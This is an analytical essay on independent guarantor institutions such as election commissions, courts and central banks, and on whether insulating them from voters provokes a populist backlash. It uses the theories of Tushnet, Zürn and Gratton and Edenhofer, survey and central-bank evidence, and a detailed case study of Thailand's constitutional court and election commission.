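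Tushnet shares some of this doubt, although he is the best-known theorist of these bodies. His book *The New Fourth Branch* includes cases in which they failed to protect democracy or even undermined it, and Tushnet (2021) ends by warning against placing too much hope in them or in any institution. The worry is that they work best where they are least needed. *Resisting Democratic Backsliding* quotes the American political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, who argue that even a well-designed constitution depends on strong informal norms. An election commission has an easy job when politicians accept those norms, but it may be the next body they take over once they have abandoned them.

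Taiwan's earlier history fits the pattern. In 1954, under a dictatorship, the constitutional court allowed legislators elected on the Chinese mainland in 1948 to stay in office indefinitely, because new elections there were impossible. In 1990 it ordered those who remained to leave by the end of 1991, but by the time of that ruling martial law had ended, the president favoured reform and the country was already becoming a democracy.

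Roznai suggests that citizens can act as a kind of fourth branch. When the Israeli government tried to curb the courts in 2023, protests grew from 20,000 people in early January to about 400,000 nationwide on one day in March, by the organisers' count. The protests and a general strike put more pressure on the government than any commission could have, and it suspended its legislation on 27 March, during the strike.

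Guardians may still be useful, however. Many governments fall between those that respect the rules and those that will stop at nothing, and would cheat if they could do it quietly. An order from the commission makes that harder, because civil servants, judges and protesters then know which election date is lawful. They can resist together without first having to agree on what the constitution means. How much this helps depends on how many governments are in that middle group, which none of the four arguments can establish.

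### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about values, above all whether fair elections need more protection from majorities than other rights do. Much of the rest is about four questions.

Critics think that insulating guarantor institutions from voters causes backlash, because people who cannot change a policy by voting will turn against the institutions that protect it. Defenders think politicians attack these institutions because they want to break the rules, and would do so however the institutions were designed. If the critics are right, making a commission harder to dismiss could put it in more danger.

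A commission with the authority to order an election may also have the authority to disqualify the likely winner. Defenders need to show either that such a body can be strong enough to order elections without being tempted to disqualify likely winners, or that others can stop it in time.

**Accountability without control.** Officials are accountable if they have to explain their conduct to others who can impose consequences, and controlled if they have to obey those others. Chief Justice Roberts thought officials answer to the public only if the president can fire them. Tushnet argues that guardians must combine independence with some accountability to politicians. In the example, parliament might question the commissioners in public, and a court might remove them for taking bribes, but the governing party must not be able to dismiss them for ordering the election.

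Tushnet's case for a fourth branch rests partly on the specialised knowledge that guarantor institutions build up. An electoral commission probably knows better than parliament how many polling stations are flooded, but that knowledge doesn't settle how many voters would have to be excluded to justify postponing the election and keeping the government in office for another year.

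## Whether insulation from elections causes the backlash

Critics who blame insulation for the backlash have to show that voters turned to populists partly because unelected bodies had put decisions beyond their control. Showing that populists dislike these bodies is not enough. The German political scientist Michael Zürn has developed a historical version of this claim, and Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer have built a formal model of a related one.

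### From similar parties to locked-in policies

Zürn wants to explain the rise of parties that are nationalist and set the will of a supposed silent majority against minority rights. He accepts that economic insecurity and resentment of cultural change both play a part, but thinks neither explains why these parties attack the political system as well as its policies. His explanation has five steps:

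1. After the Second World War, unions in Western democracies accepted open markets, and employers accepted a welfare state that protected workers from the risks. The large parties of left and right moved to the centre and grew more alike.
2. From the 1960s voters began to lose trust in parties and parliaments.
3. In the 1980s and 1990s politicians gave more power to non-majoritarian institutions, which are public authorities neither elected nor run by elected officials. Voters trusted these bodies, foreign investors found them reassuring, and politicians could blame them for unpopular decisions.
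4. The institutions locked in policies that favoured open borders, international cooperation and individual rights. The financial and refugee crises made their power more visible.
5. Voters who disliked these policies concluded that a change of government would not alter them, and turned to populists.

The final step depends on voters feeling that they cannot change policy. Someone who loses a parliamentary vote on trade can hope to win the next one, but that hope fades if a treaty or a court has settled the matter. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a similar loss of control over economic policy in Europe during the past 40 years, and Bellamy makes the same complaint.

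The political scientist Yascha Mounk thinks legislatures are also to blame. *The Undemocratic Dilemma* (2018) attributes the weaker link between public opinion and policy partly to legislatures' loss of power and partly to money in politics, which has made them less representative. Returning powers to parliament would therefore solve only part of the problem, and it would create another, because voters expect a standard of government that parliament cannot provide without some of the unelected bodies.

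### The data behind the sequence

Zürn tests his account mainly on sixteen countries that were electoral democracies at the start of this century. Trust surveys go back furthest in the United States, where the share of people who thought politicians cared about their views fell from over 70 per cent in 1958 to just over 30 per cent in 2004. Surveys in Sweden and France show a similar decline. Confidence in parliament also fell across most of the sixteen after the early 1980s, though it recovered a little from the mid-2000s.

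More than 85 per cent of people in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, wanted a democratic political system. Many of them had little confidence in parliaments and parties and preferred institutions that do not depend on majorities. For a long time, people trusted courts and central banks much more than parliaments. This counts against the view that insulation is unpopular in itself, since it seems to have been part of these institutions' appeal. Zürn replies that trust in them declined as they made more decisions and took more of the blame.

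Zürn measures the power of unelected institutions with an index based on how many of seventeen policy sectors have an independent regulator and how much authority 34 international organisations have. The index more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, and rose in all sixteen countries it covers.

The evidence that these institutions favour openness comes from 11,810 public statements about borders and international authority, drawn from the media of five countries and from debates at the European Parliament and the United Nations. Coders scored each statement from 1 (most open) to 4 (most closed). Legislators averaged about 2.1, judges and experts between 1.6 and 1.7, and representatives of international organisations 1.5. But members of the executive, including national governments, also averaged between 1.6 and 1.7. Since many of them owed their jobs to elections, being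 unelected cannot explain the whole difference. Zürn regards governments as part of the same cosmopolitan elite, unless populists control them. That may be true, but the complaint is then about elites rather than insulation from elections.

The last link is the weakest. Populist parties' share of the vote began to grow in the 1990s, after the institutions had gained power, and grew faster from about 2005. The correlation between the index and the populist vote is 0.227, so a linear relationship would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the vote. Two things that increase over the same decades are often correlated even if neither causes the other. Zürn presents the exercise as a check that his account is plausible and does not call it a rigorous test.

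He also cites European survey data in which people who feel they have little influence on politics are more likely to vote for populists. This fits his account well, but populist leaders tell their supporters that the system ignores them, so supporting populists may partly cause the feeling.

Poland is a difficult case. Confidence in its parliament fell from 55 per cent in the early years of democracy to about 11 per cent some two decades later, and populists went on to win power. But communist Poland never had the post-war bargain between unions and employers with which the sequence begins. Zürn says his full explanation applies only to long-established democracies, and that the story of a silenced majority then spread to newer ones. But if the story can spread by itself, a populist party can use it without decades of delegation in its own country.

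### A model in which the experts are unbiased

Gratton, an economist, and Edenhofer, a political scientist, argue that a backlash can happen even if the experts are unbiased. Their paper, *The Rise and Fall of Technocratic Democracies*, concerns technocracy, or government by experts justified by the quality of their decisions. They know that real experts have biases, but assume that experts choose whatever produces the greatest total welfare. Their article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, illustrates how such choices can conflict with majority rule. In their example, a society of 100 people must choose between two policies, which benefit them as follows.

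| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 voters | 11 | 10 |
| Each of the other 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Total for all 100 | 660 | 1,000 |

A majority votes for A, which gives each of its members one unit more than B would and everyone else ten fewer. An expert who adds up the benefits picks B because its total is higher. (The article prints the totals as 66 and 100. They should be 660 and 1,000, which does not affect the comparison.)

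Votes record which policy people prefer but not how strongly, and the expert considers both. A political constitutionalist could reply that no official can measure the strength of people's preferences so neatly, and that officials who claim to are choosing whose interests count more.

The majority might still want the expert to decide in future. Suppose its members think that next time they could be among the 40. If elected politicians decide, they will get 11 if they are in the majority and 0 if they are not. If the expert decides, they will get 10 either way. When q is their chance of staying in the majority, they do better with the expert if

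11q < 10

which means that they should delegate if their chance of losing is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. They give up one unit when they win in order to protect ten when they lose. This is the same reasoning as Ginsburg's insurance theory of courts, but Gratton and Edenhofer are more interested in what happens when a later majority can cancel the insurance.

### Three possible futures

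How later majorities act depends on how secure they feel and whether the experts keep favouring the same people. The model has three long-run outcomes.

In a stable technocracy, majorities change often, and the experts' decisions help different groups at different times. Every group expects to need protection at some point, so each new majority leaves the experts in charge.

In a stable majoritarian democracy, elected politicians keep almost all decisions for themselves. This happens when the largest group is confident of staying in power. It can also happen when a different issue is likely to dominate politics soon, because politicians gain little by protecting a policy that will no longer matter much.

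The third outcome is a cycle in which a country keeps switching between the two systems. This happens when majorities are moderately secure, the same issue stays important for a long time, and the experts keep siding with the same group.

The earlier figures show why. Suppose enough voters change sides to give B's supporters a majority of 60 to 40. B is still better for total welfare, by 1,000 to 440. B's supporters lose nothing by delegating the decision to experts, who will choose B, and delegation protects them if they later lose power. But when A's supporters regain the majority, the arrangement leaves each of them one unit worse off and gives them nothing in return, because if they lost power again they would get B with or without the experts. They therefore take the decision back, and B's supporters delegate it again when they next can.

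In UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw*, which describes the research, Gratton and Edenhofer call technocratic democracies "victims of their own success", because experts who maximise welfare will sometimes frustrate a majority. They think the United States, and perhaps most Western democracies, are now in an unstable cycle of this kind. In recent decades, they argue, liberal majorities gave experts and judges more power for fear that later majorities would undo their policies on trade, climate and minority rights.

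The model only partly supports the critics. Voters in it do not object to insulation as such, and a fully insulated body can last indefinitely if it spreads the losses from its decisions across different people. It is in danger when the same people lose year after year and then win an election.

Edenhofer and Edenhofer, in slides prepared for a German state ministry in 2026, distinguish two uses of delegation. It can protect a majority from its own temptations, as the ropes protected Ulysses, or it can entrench the interests of today's majority against future ones. Only the second use creates a group with a lasting reason to reverse the delegation, but one institution can do both.

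Germany's "debt brake", which limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of national income, is a good example. The two largest parties, the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats, put it into the constitution in 2009, and for years no major party contested it. In late 2023 the constitutional court interpreted it strictly, which wrecked the budget of a coalition led by the Social Democrats and helped bring the government down early. According to UNSW BusinessThink, centre-left parties took the ruling as a sign that the rule would consistently favour supporters of tight budgets, and pressed for reform. That fits the model, though a government short of money might want to loosen a borrowing limit however it expected the court to rule in future.

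Britain's Climate Change Committee, created in 2008, has much less power. It proposes limits on emissions, which the government must set twelve years ahead. In 2011, during a period of spending cuts, ministers considered ignoring its advice but decided not to. Later politicians were more hostile, as the costs became clearer to particular groups of voters. A body that only gives advice may therefore still face a backlash if voters blame it for the policy.

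### How stronger checks can backfire

Gratton and Edenhofer warn that strengthening checks on the government in response to such cycles may increase the danger to democracy in the long run. The checks are meant to stop a majority angry with the experts from damaging democracy as well, but voters who trust the checks have less to fear from a candidate with autocratic leanings, and so less reason to vote against one. Gratton and Edenhofer point to Trump supporters who dismissed warnings about him because they thought American institutions would restrain him.

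Another invented calculation shows how safeguards against autocracy could make it more likely. Suppose A's supporters would each gain 4 units over a parliamentary term by taking power back from the experts. To do so, they must elect a leader who might become an autocrat, in which case each of them would lose 100 units. If the risk is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, so they leave the experts alone. New safeguards then cut the risk to 2 per cent. The expected loss falls to 2, so they go ahead, and they do so again each time they regain power. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has ended in autocracy is about 18 per cent, compared with zero before the safeguards, when they made no attempts.

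The result depends on safeguards being strong enough to reassure voters but too weak to be reliable. If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of producing an autocracy, ten attempts would produce one only about 1 per cent of the time. Gratton concludes that "beefing up checks and balances is not really the solution", but the same reasoning could support making them much stronger. The reasoning works better as an argument against half-measures, although a government designing a safeguard can rarely know in advance whether it will be reliable.

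*Liberty, Security, and Accountability* (Gratton and Lee 2022) presents a related model that puts more weight on information. Voters care about both liberty and economic security, and during a crisis they may reasonably prefer a government that breaks constitutional limits to provide more security. But breaking those limits also lets the government manipulate information, which makes it harder for voters to hold it to account. In the model, some features of liberal constitutions can lead voters to choose such governments, which then stay in power for too long, or even permanently. This suggests that some checks can do more than others. A check that protects the news and the vote count from manipulation gives voters a chance to correct their mistake, whatever led them to make it.

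### Central banks when populism rises

These models show what could happen under certain assumptions. Central banks offer some of the best data on what does happen, because economists have long scored the laws that protect them. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan used two such indexes for around 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. The indexes cover matters such as who appoints the bank's leaders, how freely it sets policy and whether it may lend to the government. The researchers measured populism by political parties' rhetoric and allowed for other influences such as public debt, exchange rates and existing checks and balances.

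When populism rose within a country, the legal independence of its central bank tended to fall. The estimated drop was about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on the other, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Populist governments were no more likely than others to remove a central bank governor early. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that dismissals are too visible and may alarm investors, so governments prefer to change the law or apply pressure. Research cited by UNSW BusinessThink found that inflation rises by just under ten percentage points on average in the five years after populists are elected. That is consistent with successful pressure on central banks, though populists may also cause inflation by spending more. Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve, seven years after these data end, shows that some governments will try dismissal despite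 its visibility.

Like the research on courts and elections under populists in office, the study supports the claim that populism endangers independent bodies, but it does not show that independence caused the populism. Defenders would expect the same pattern if populists simply wanted cheaper credit and disliked being refused it. Both trends could also have a common cause, such as a financial crisis that makes voters angry and governments desperate for money.

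Comparisons between countries provide limited evidence. On average, central banks were neither more nor less independent in countries with more populist politics. Insulation could still encourage populism, because populists weaken the banks once in office and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would be whether populism grew faster afterwards in countries that made their central banks independent for outside reasons, such as meeting a condition for joining the European Union. Even that test would be imperfect, since membership changed much else at the same time.

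### What voters think of weakening the courts

If people resent courts because they cannot control them, they should welcome reforms that give elected politicians more control. Engst and Gschwend, in *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, tested this with over 11,000 people in nine European countries, some with stable democracies and others where governments had been weakening democratic rules. Each person repeatedly chose between two imaginary packages of reform to the country's highest court. Three of the reforms reduced its independence:

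- The government would appoint half of the judges.
- Parliament would have to confirm every judge again every three years, and those it rejected would leave within a month.
- Parliament could override a ruling with 75 per cent of the vote.

The fourth reform was neutral and gave the court more administrative staff to handle its caseload. The packages also varied how the court responded and who proposed the change. The proposer could be the government, a party of the left, right or centre, or a non-partisan committee of legal experts, which let the researchers test whether people would accept a weaker court when their own side proposed it.

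In all nine countries people tended to prefer the neutral reform. Even the government's supporters were generally less willing to back changes that would have given it more power over judges. The preference was weaker where politics was more polarised and where people trusted the courts less.

The override is the most revealing option because it is mild. Few governments control three-quarters of a parliament, so they would usually need opposition votes to use it. If people still prefer to leave the court alone, most of them do not seem to object to its insulation from elections. But the alternative, hiring clerks, is easy to like. Nobody in the experiment had to give up a tax cut or a stricter border policy to protect the judges, whereas real governments usually attack courts that have blocked something their voters want.

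A backlash also does not need majority support. Populist parties won an average of about 22 per cent of the vote in 33 European countries in 2018, and a party with that much support can enter a coalition and demand changes to the courts. The average respondent's views may be a poor guide to how those voters think.

The link with polarisation and distrust also fits both readings. Critics can say that courts lose protection when they lose the public's trust, perhaps because of their own rulings. Defenders can reply that politicians who want to control a court begin by telling people not to trust it.

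### From central banks to election commissions

None of this evidence is about election commissions. The seventeen sectors in Zürn's index include electricity, pensions, telecommunications and central banking, but not elections or constitutional courts. The evidence applies to commissions only if their work creates the same kind of resentment.

When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowers pay more, and they may keep losing whichever party governs. An honest vote count has no regular losers of that kind, so by Gratton and Edenhofer's reasoning, parties that expect to win some elections and lose others should want to keep it. Zürn's explanation applies even less well, because voters may resent a body that prevents them from changing policy at an election, but an honest count allows them to change it.

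The United States also shows that people can lose faith in a vote count even when the officials in charge are not insulated from elections. In most American states the official in charge of elections is an elected politician, yet many of Trump's supporters believed his claim that the 2020 election had been stolen. Attacks on vote counting are therefore better explained by leaders having lost, or expecting to lose, than by insulation.

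Commissions that do more than count votes are different. If a commission's rulings on identity documents or district boundaries hurt the same party at every election, that party has the same reason to abolish it as A's supporters had to overrule the experts. Disqualifying a popular candidate comes closest to what Zürn describes, because voters learn that they cannot get the change they want, however many of them vote for it.

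## Thailand's constitutional court and election commission

In two decades, Thai courts have removed five prime ministers and dissolved three parties that had won elections, according to an Associated Press report in Khaosod English, *What to Know After the Top Court in Thailand* (2025). Most of the targets had challenged the army-backed royalist establishment. The Constitutional Court made all but one of these decisions, some at the request of the election commission. Both bodies were created as liberal reforms, which makes Thailand an awkward case for defenders of guarantor institutions.

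### A reform to clean up politics

In May 1992 soldiers in Bangkok killed dozens of people protesting against an unelected prime minister from the army. The reform campaign that followed also targeted elected politicians. Candidates bought votes, coalitions soon fell apart, and the interior ministry, headed by a politician, ran the elections. Parliament set up a 99-member drafting assembly, whose constitution took effect in October 1997.

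The drafters wanted stronger governments and stronger checks on them. They made it difficult for parliament to bring down a prime minister by requiring the signatures of 200 of the 500 MPs just to introduce a motion of no confidence. To compensate, they created an independent election commission, an anti-corruption commission, ombudsmen and a Constitutional Court of fifteen judges. Voters would elect a Senate whose members could not belong to parties, and the Senate would choose the commissioners and eight of the judges.

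The plan's drafters did not anticipate Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire whose populist party, Thai Rak Thai, won the 2001 election. In 2005 it won 377 seats, leaving the other parties with 123, too few to propose a vote of no confidence in him. Critics accused his party of winning over enough senators to influence appointments to the watchdogs.

### Two coups and three kinds of Senate

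The army overthrew Thaksin in September 2006, scrapped the constitution and abolished the court. The army seized power again in May 2014 but kept the court. Each coup led to a new constitution with a different kind of Senate, and the Senate's approval is the last step in most appointments to the court and the commission.

| Constitution | Constitutional Court | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 judges, nine-year terms | 200 members, all elected |
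| 2007 | 9 judges, nine-year terms | 150 members, about half elected and half chosen by a panel of judges and heads of watchdogs |
| 2017 | 9 judges, seven-year terms | 250 members chosen by the military government until 2024, then 200 chosen by the candidates themselves |

Appointments under Thailand's 2007 constitution were circular. The president of the Constitutional Court and the chair of the election commission sat on the panel that chose the appointed senators, who voted on new judges and commissioners. In 2013 the governing party tried to make the whole Senate elected again. The court struck down the amendment, by five votes to four on its substance, and so preserved the half-appointed Senate that approved the court's own judges.

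Politicians also lost influence over nominations. Under the 1997 constitution, four of the thirteen members of the committee that proposed outside experts for the court were party representatives. Its successor under the 2017 constitution has nine members, and only the speaker of the lower house and the leader of the opposition come from electoral politics. When the terms of five judges ended in 2017, the military government put off replacing them, and they stayed for almost three more years.

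### How a case reaches the court

The judges cannot start a case themselves. To remove a minister under the 2017 constitution, a tenth of the members of either house must sign a petition arguing that the minister lacks a qualification for office. The president of that house sends it to the court. If the judges accept the case, they can suspend the minister immediately, and they later decide the case by simple majority. JURIST's *Thailand prime minister dismissed for constitutional violation* notes that nobody can appeal the ruling.

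A tenth of today's Senate is 20 people, and a majority of the nine judges is five, so 25 people whom voters did not elect can remove a prime minister chosen by an elected lower house.

The dissolution of a party normally begins with a complaint to the election commission. The commission investigates, votes and, if it finds enough evidence, asks the court to dissolve the party. Anyone who believes that someone is trying to overthrow the constitutional monarchy can also complain to the attorney general and, after fifteen days without action, go directly to the court. The ombudsman can forward citizens' complaints to the court as well.

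### The party dissolutions

| Date | Party | Ground | Vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2007 | Thai Rak Thai | Paid small parties to stand against it | 9–0 | Five-year bans for 111 executives |
| 2 December 2008 | People's Power and two coalition partners | Electoral fraud by a party executive | 9–0, 9–0 and 8–1 | Fall of the government and five-year bans for 109 executives |
| 7 March 2019 | Thai Raksa Chart | Nominated the king's sister for prime minister | 9–0 | Removal from an election 17 days away and ten-year bans |
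| 21 February 2020 | Future Forward | Borrowed 191 million baht from its leader | 7–2 | Ten-year bans for 16 executives |
| 7 August 2024 | Move Forward | Campaigned to amend the royal insult law | 9–0 | Ten-year bans for 11 executives |

The 2007 case arose from an election in April 2006 that the main opposition parties boycotted. A candidate without an opponent needed votes from 20 per cent of registered voters to win, so Thai Rak Thai paid tiny parties to field opponents. A tribunal of senior judges heard the case because the coup-makers had abolished the constitutional court. The judges voted unanimously to dissolve Thai Rak Thai but split six to three over the bans, which rested on a decree the coup-makers had issued after the offence. On the same day, the tribunal cleared the Democrats, Thaksin's main rivals.

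People's Power was Thaksin's party under a new name, and it won the next election. The 2007 constitution treated a whole party as guilty if one of its executives committed electoral fraud and the others failed to stop it. This left the judges less choice than critics often suggest, though the rule was harsh. Under it, more than a hundred people lost their political rights for offences most of them had not committed.

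The Future Forward case required more interpretation, because the law limited a person's donations to a party to 10 million baht a year but did not mention loans. The majority decided that the loan's generous terms made it partly a disguised benefit, and that the party had accepted money it should have known was unlawful.

In 2021, 44 Move Forward MPs signed a bill to soften the law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to 15 years in prison for each offence. The House never debated the bill. In 2023 the party campaigned on a pledge to change the law and won more seats than any other. The court ruled that the pledge amounted to an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, as BSS's *Thai opposition leader goes on trial over royal insult law* (2026) recounts. The ruling resembles militant democracy in form, but Move Forward had proposed to change a criminal law through parliament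 and had not threatened elections.

Voters continued to support these parties' successors. Pheu Thai, which succeeded People's Power, won the 2011 election. Future Forward received about 6 million votes in 2019, and its successor, Move Forward, received about 14 million in 2023. Student protests began within days of Future Forward's dissolution and grew during 2020 into demands to reform the monarchy, a subject that no large party had dared to raise. These events are some of the best evidence that overruling voters provokes a backlash, but they are not conclusive, because the pandemic and years of rule by former generals also turned voters against the government.

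### Five prime ministers

| Prime minister | Date | Ground | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samak Sundaravej | 9 September 2008 | Took payment for hosting a television cooking show | 9–0 |
| Somchai Wongsawat | 2 December 2008 | Was an executive of People's Power when the court dissolved it | 9–0 |
| Yingluck Shinawatra | 7 May 2014 | Transferred a senior security official to benefit a relative | 9–0 |
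| Srettha Thavisin | 14 August 2024 | Appointed a minister with a prison record | 5–4 |
| Paetongtarn Shinawatra | 29 August 2025 | Breached ethical standards in a telephone call | 6–3 |

Somchai is Thaksin's brother-in-law, Yingluck his sister and Paetongtarn his daughter. Samak and Srettha led governments of parties allied to him.

The court removed Samak for breaking a ban on ministers working for private companies. He said he had received only expenses, but the judges used a dictionary to decide that he was an employee. The constitution allowed no penalty milder than removal. Parliament could have re-elected him the same week, but his party chose Somchai.

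In 2011, Yingluck's government moved the head of the National Security Council to another post. This led to a vacancy at the top of the police, which was filled by a relative of Thaksin by marriage. An administrative court found the transfer unlawful. The Constitutional Court then held that Yingluck had abused her position, and it removed her and nine other ministers. The army seized power fifteen days after that ruling.

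The two latest removals depended on the 2017 constitution's requirement that ministers be "of evident integrity" and not seriously violate ethical standards. The constitution has the Constitutional Court and the other watchdogs write those standards together, so the judges enforce a code they helped to write. Srettha fell because he had appointed Pichit Chuenban, who had been jailed over an attempt to bribe court officials.

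On 15 June 2025, during a border dispute, Paetongtarn phoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader and an old friend of her father. She called him "uncle" and seemed to criticise a Thai army commander. Hun Sen leaked the call. Thirty-six senators petitioned the court, which suspended her on 1 July. She apologised and said she had been using a negotiating tactic to avoid conflict. Six judges found that she had put personal ties above the national interest.

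Many Thais thought the call was disgraceful, and they may have been right. But MPs and voters usually judge whether a prime minister was too soft in a negotiation. MPs had already begun to do so, since Bhumjaithai, Pheu Thai's largest coalition partner, left the government as soon as the call became public. Its leader, Anutin Charnvirakul, replaced Paetongtarn as prime minister.

### A ballot that officials could trace

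Anutin's party won the election of 8 February 2026 decisively and formed a coalition with more than 290 of the 500 seats. Most ballots carried a barcode or a QR code. According to Xinhua's *Thailand's constitutional court to rule on validity of February election ballots* (2026), 22 people or groups complained to the ombudsman that officials could use the codes to find out how someone had voted. The ombudsman took the matter to the court.

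On 28 September the judges upheld the election. They approved the QR codes on constituency ballots unanimously and the barcodes on party-list ballots by eight votes to one. Bangkokbiznews' *ศาล รธน.ปิดคดีบาร์โค้ด บทเรียนเลือกตั้ง กกต* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the main factual claim, that scanning a party-list barcode gave the number of the stub from which an official had torn the ballot. The stub carried the voter's name and signature, so someone with both the ballot and the stub could identify the voter.

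The judges reasoned that secrecy can be conditional. Codes help to detect forged ballots, and the court considered the storage of the ballots, stubs and voter lists "sufficiently safe" (Reuters, 2026, *Thailand court rejects challenge to ballot secrecy in 2026 election*). The court still advised the commission not to use such codes again.

The same court had annulled the election of April 2006, which Thaksin's party won, partly because officials had arranged the polling booths so that onlookers might have seen how people voted. The judges did not treat secrecy as conditional. The contrast with the 2026 decision looks bad, but the cases differ in other ways. The 2006 judges also found that the government had called the vote at too short notice, and the opposition's boycott had left some seats empty. None of those judges took part in the 2026 decision.

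The court's March 2014 ruling is harder to defend. Protesters against Yingluck's government had blocked some polling stations, and the court annulled the whole election because voting had not taken place everywhere on the same day. It could have let the commission complete the vote in the blocked areas instead. The ruling rewarded the people who had obstructed the election and showed later protesters that a minority can cancel a national vote by stopping part of it. Coups followed both annulments within months.

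### The commission and the senators

The Senate that took office in 2024 was the first to use the permanent system in the 2017 constitution. Candidates from 20 sectors, such as education and industry, voted for one another over three rounds, and ordinary citizens had no vote. Lohatepanont, a writer on Thai politics, knows of no other country that uses such a process (*Where We Stand on the Senate Collusion Case*, a 2026 primer). Because only candidates can vote, an organised group can gain votes by paying people to become candidates.

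Allegations of this emerged soon afterwards. On 14 September 2026 the election commission accused 77 people of fraud, including 26 sitting senators, and said it would refer them to the Supreme Court. According to The Straits Times' *More than 20 Thai senators accused of election fraud* (2026), a government investigation had reportedly implicated 229 people, including senior members of Bhumjaithai and more than 130 of the 200 senators.

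The commission's own list of suspects had 427 names, including Anutin's, but it referred nobody from his party, by a vote of five to two. Lohatepanont (2026), in *Bhumjaithai Avoids Court in Senate Collusion Case*, relays an observation that the Senate chosen by the military had appointed both dissenters, while the new Senate had appointed four of the five commissioners in the majority. Senators under suspicion had thus helped choose the people who decided whether to accuse them.

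Seven votes are too few to prove that this affected the result. If the remaining commissioner also dates from the military's Senate, three of the seven do, and two dissenters picked at random would both be among those three one time in seven. Regardless of how its members voted, this guarantor institution had the same conflict of interest that Tushnet thinks should disqualify a governing party from judging its own elections.

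The commission had already faced suspicion after the 2019 election, because it settled how to convert votes into party-list seats only once everyone knew each party's vote total. Its formula gave one seat each to eleven small parties, although none had reached the roughly 71,000 votes that a seat seemed to require. Most of them joined the coalition of Prayut Chan-o-cha, the general who had led the 2014 coup. The law was ambiguous, and the commission's reading may have been legally sound, but announcing the formula before the vote would have protected it from the accusation that it was choosing the winner.

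### One bill, three proceedings

The 2021 bill led to a ruling in January 2024 that Move Forward must stop campaigning on the royal insult law, and then to the party's dissolution. The bill's 44 signatories now face a third proceeding. The day after the February 2026 election, the anti-corruption commission was reported to have decided unanimously to pursue them for a serious breach of ethics. It took the case to the Supreme Court in April. The defendants include nine sitting MPs and Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut, also an MP, who leads the People's Party, which succeeded Move Forward and came second in the election. The defendants could be barred from political office for life and from voting for ten years.

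The prosecution has tried to link the bill to the street protests of 2020. The defence argues that proposing laws is an MP's job and that scholars had discussed this reform long before. SpringNews (2026), a Thai news site, reports that the anti-corruption commission finished with its nine witnesses on 27 October, that thirteen experts are submitting written statements for the defence, and that the court plans to finish hearing evidence by March 2027.

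The case goes further than the dissolution. Punishing the people who signed the bill discourages MPs from raising the subject at all, and a legislature can correct a bad law only if its members are free to propose changes. An unconstitutional bill does no harm unless parliament passes it, and the court could then strike it down.

### Who may write the next constitution

On 8 February, Thais also voted on whether to begin writing a new constitution (Ahmad, 2026, *Thailand New Constitution Vote*). The court had already ruled in September 2025 that voters could not directly choose the drafters.

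Politicians were unsure what the ruling allowed. In June 2026 Bhumjaithai withdrew its signatures from Pheu Thai's draft amendment on how to choose the drafters because it feared the amendment conflicted with the ruling. According to the Thai news site Prachatai (2026), Bhumjaithai, as the leading party in government, did not want to risk a petition that might threaten the government's stability.

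Later that month three of the judges met a parliamentary committee in private. According to the committee's account, which Prachatai published, the judges said voters could elect the entire drafting assembly but not the smaller committee that would write the text. Nikorn Chamnong of Bhumjaithai objected that the opinions of a few judges bind nobody. Parit Wacharasindhu of the People's Party replied that the court's president had described this as the shared intention of all the judges (both reported in Prachatai 2026).

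Parit's interpretation is more favourable to voters, but a private meeting is a poor way to establish it. The judges can change their minds, which would leave a party that relied on the conversation with no defence. The court can also affect politics without deciding a case, as it did when Bhumjaithai changed its position because someone might file a petition.

### The defence of the court

Defenders of the court can first argue that one political family may keep losing in court because it keeps breaking the law. Thai Rak Thai did pay small parties to stand, an executive of People's Power did commit electoral fraud, and Samak did take money for his cooking show. The judges did not invent the rules against these acts.

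They can also say that the ordinary checks had failed. When the opposition was too small to propose a vote of no confidence, somebody else had to restrain Thaksin, whose government had a poor record on press freedom and whose 2003 war on drugs left more than 2,000 people dead. Issacharoff makes this argument from a failing legislature against Waldron. It fitted Thailand fairly well in 2005 but less well in 2024, when Srettha led a coalition of rival parties and faced a large opposition.

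Another argument is that removing a prime minister by court judgment is better than a coup, because parliament can elect a successor within days or weeks, as it did in 2008, 2024 and 2025. In 2006 and 2014, however, the court's decisions left the country without a working parliament, and the army then presented itself as the only solution.

The defence is weakest on proportionality. A court can punish the person who bought votes, annul an unlawful transfer or order a party to return a loan. Dissolving a party with millions of voters is a much larger penalty, and it falls mostly on people who did nothing wrong.

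### Testing the charge of bias

Eight people have been prime minister since January 2008, not counting caretakers. The court removed all five who led governments of Thaksin's parties and none of the other three, Abhisit Vejjajiva, Prayut and Anutin. The chance of picking exactly those five at random from the eight is 1 in 56, or just under 2 per cent. This slightly overstates the evidence because the removals were connected. Somchai took office only because Samak had lost it. The calculation also does not show whether the judges were biased or the prime ministers they removed broke more rules.

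Replies sometimes cite two well-known acquittals. In August 2001 the court cleared Thaksin of hiding assets by putting shares in the names of his servants and others. The anti-corruption commission had found against him, and a conviction would have barred him from politics for five years. The vote was eight to seven, but the majority disagreed on the reason. Four judges thought the rule did not apply to him, and four thought he had not acted deliberately, so more judges found him guilty than supported either ground for acquittal.

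The acquittal shows that the original court was not set against Thaksin, but not that it was impartial. He had just won an election by a wide margin and his supporters had campaigned for his acquittal, so the judges may have been reluctant to defy the most powerful person in the country. That would also explain why later judges ruled against him, after the army had become more powerful than he was.

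The other acquittal, in September 2022, helps the defence even less. Prime ministers may serve no more than eight years, and Prayut had taken office in August 2014. The court suspended him while it considered the case, then ruled by six votes to three that the count began in April 2017, when the current constitution took effect. This was a respectable reading, since laws normally apply only to the future. But it gave Prayut, a coup leader, the benefit of a principle that the 2007 tribunal had denied to Thaksin's colleagues when it applied a new penalty to their past conduct.

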